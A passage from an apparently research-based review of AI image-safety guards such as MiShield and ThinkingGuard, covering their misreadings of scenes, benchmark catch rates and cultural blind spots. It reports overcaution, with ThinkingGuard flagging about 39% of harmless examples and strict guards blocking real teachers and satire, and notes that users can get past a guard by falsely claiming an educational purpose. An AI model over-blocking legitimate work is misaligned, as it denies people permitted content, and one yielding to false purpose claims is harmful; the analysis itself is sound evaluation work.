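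Lv and colleagues describe cases in which a model's reasoning led to wrong conclusions. GPT-5.4 interpreted tickets, cash and handwritten records as an illegal deal, although they fitted an ordinary exchange between collectors. MiShield mistook some green objects in a crate of straw for a landmine. It also missed a harmful scene, interpreting tablets and a digital scale as somebody packing sweets. In each case, the model constructed a plausible story around an ambiguous scene, and it uses the same ability to recognise underage drinking.

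News, education and satire make this harder because they often need to show something bad. An article about underage drinking may need a picture of it, and a guard that reads the whole request can take that purpose into account. But the guard has to trust the user's description of the purpose, and anybody can claim to be a teacher. A guard strict enough to reject false claims would also block real teachers. The tests of MiShield and ThinkingGuard give no separate results for news or satire. OpenAI's card lists religious satire among the content its safeguards should protect against, so blocking it may count as a success there, although many people would consider some of it legitimate.

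Cultural judgements are another weak point. In the TriggerBench category for region and belief, GPT-5.1 caught 18.9% of harmful examples and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 30.0%, well below their averages. ThinkingGuard caught 76.7%, but by the same calculation as before, it also flagged about 39% of the harmless examples. Training can make a guard more alert to religion and local custom without teaching it which scenes people in a particular place would find offensive. All four annotators for MiShield had backgrounds in computer science and artificial intelligence, and people with other backgrounds might have labelled some examples differently.

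A provider can supply missing cultural knowledge in the policy. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they used LLaVA-Guard to recheck their pictures while building TwoHamsters. They gave it the concepts in each picture, the harm the combination might cause and the group it might target, and people still reviewed the unclear cases. This is practical for 51 known pairs, but as with COGFD's graphs, somebody has to notice a new insult before it can be added.
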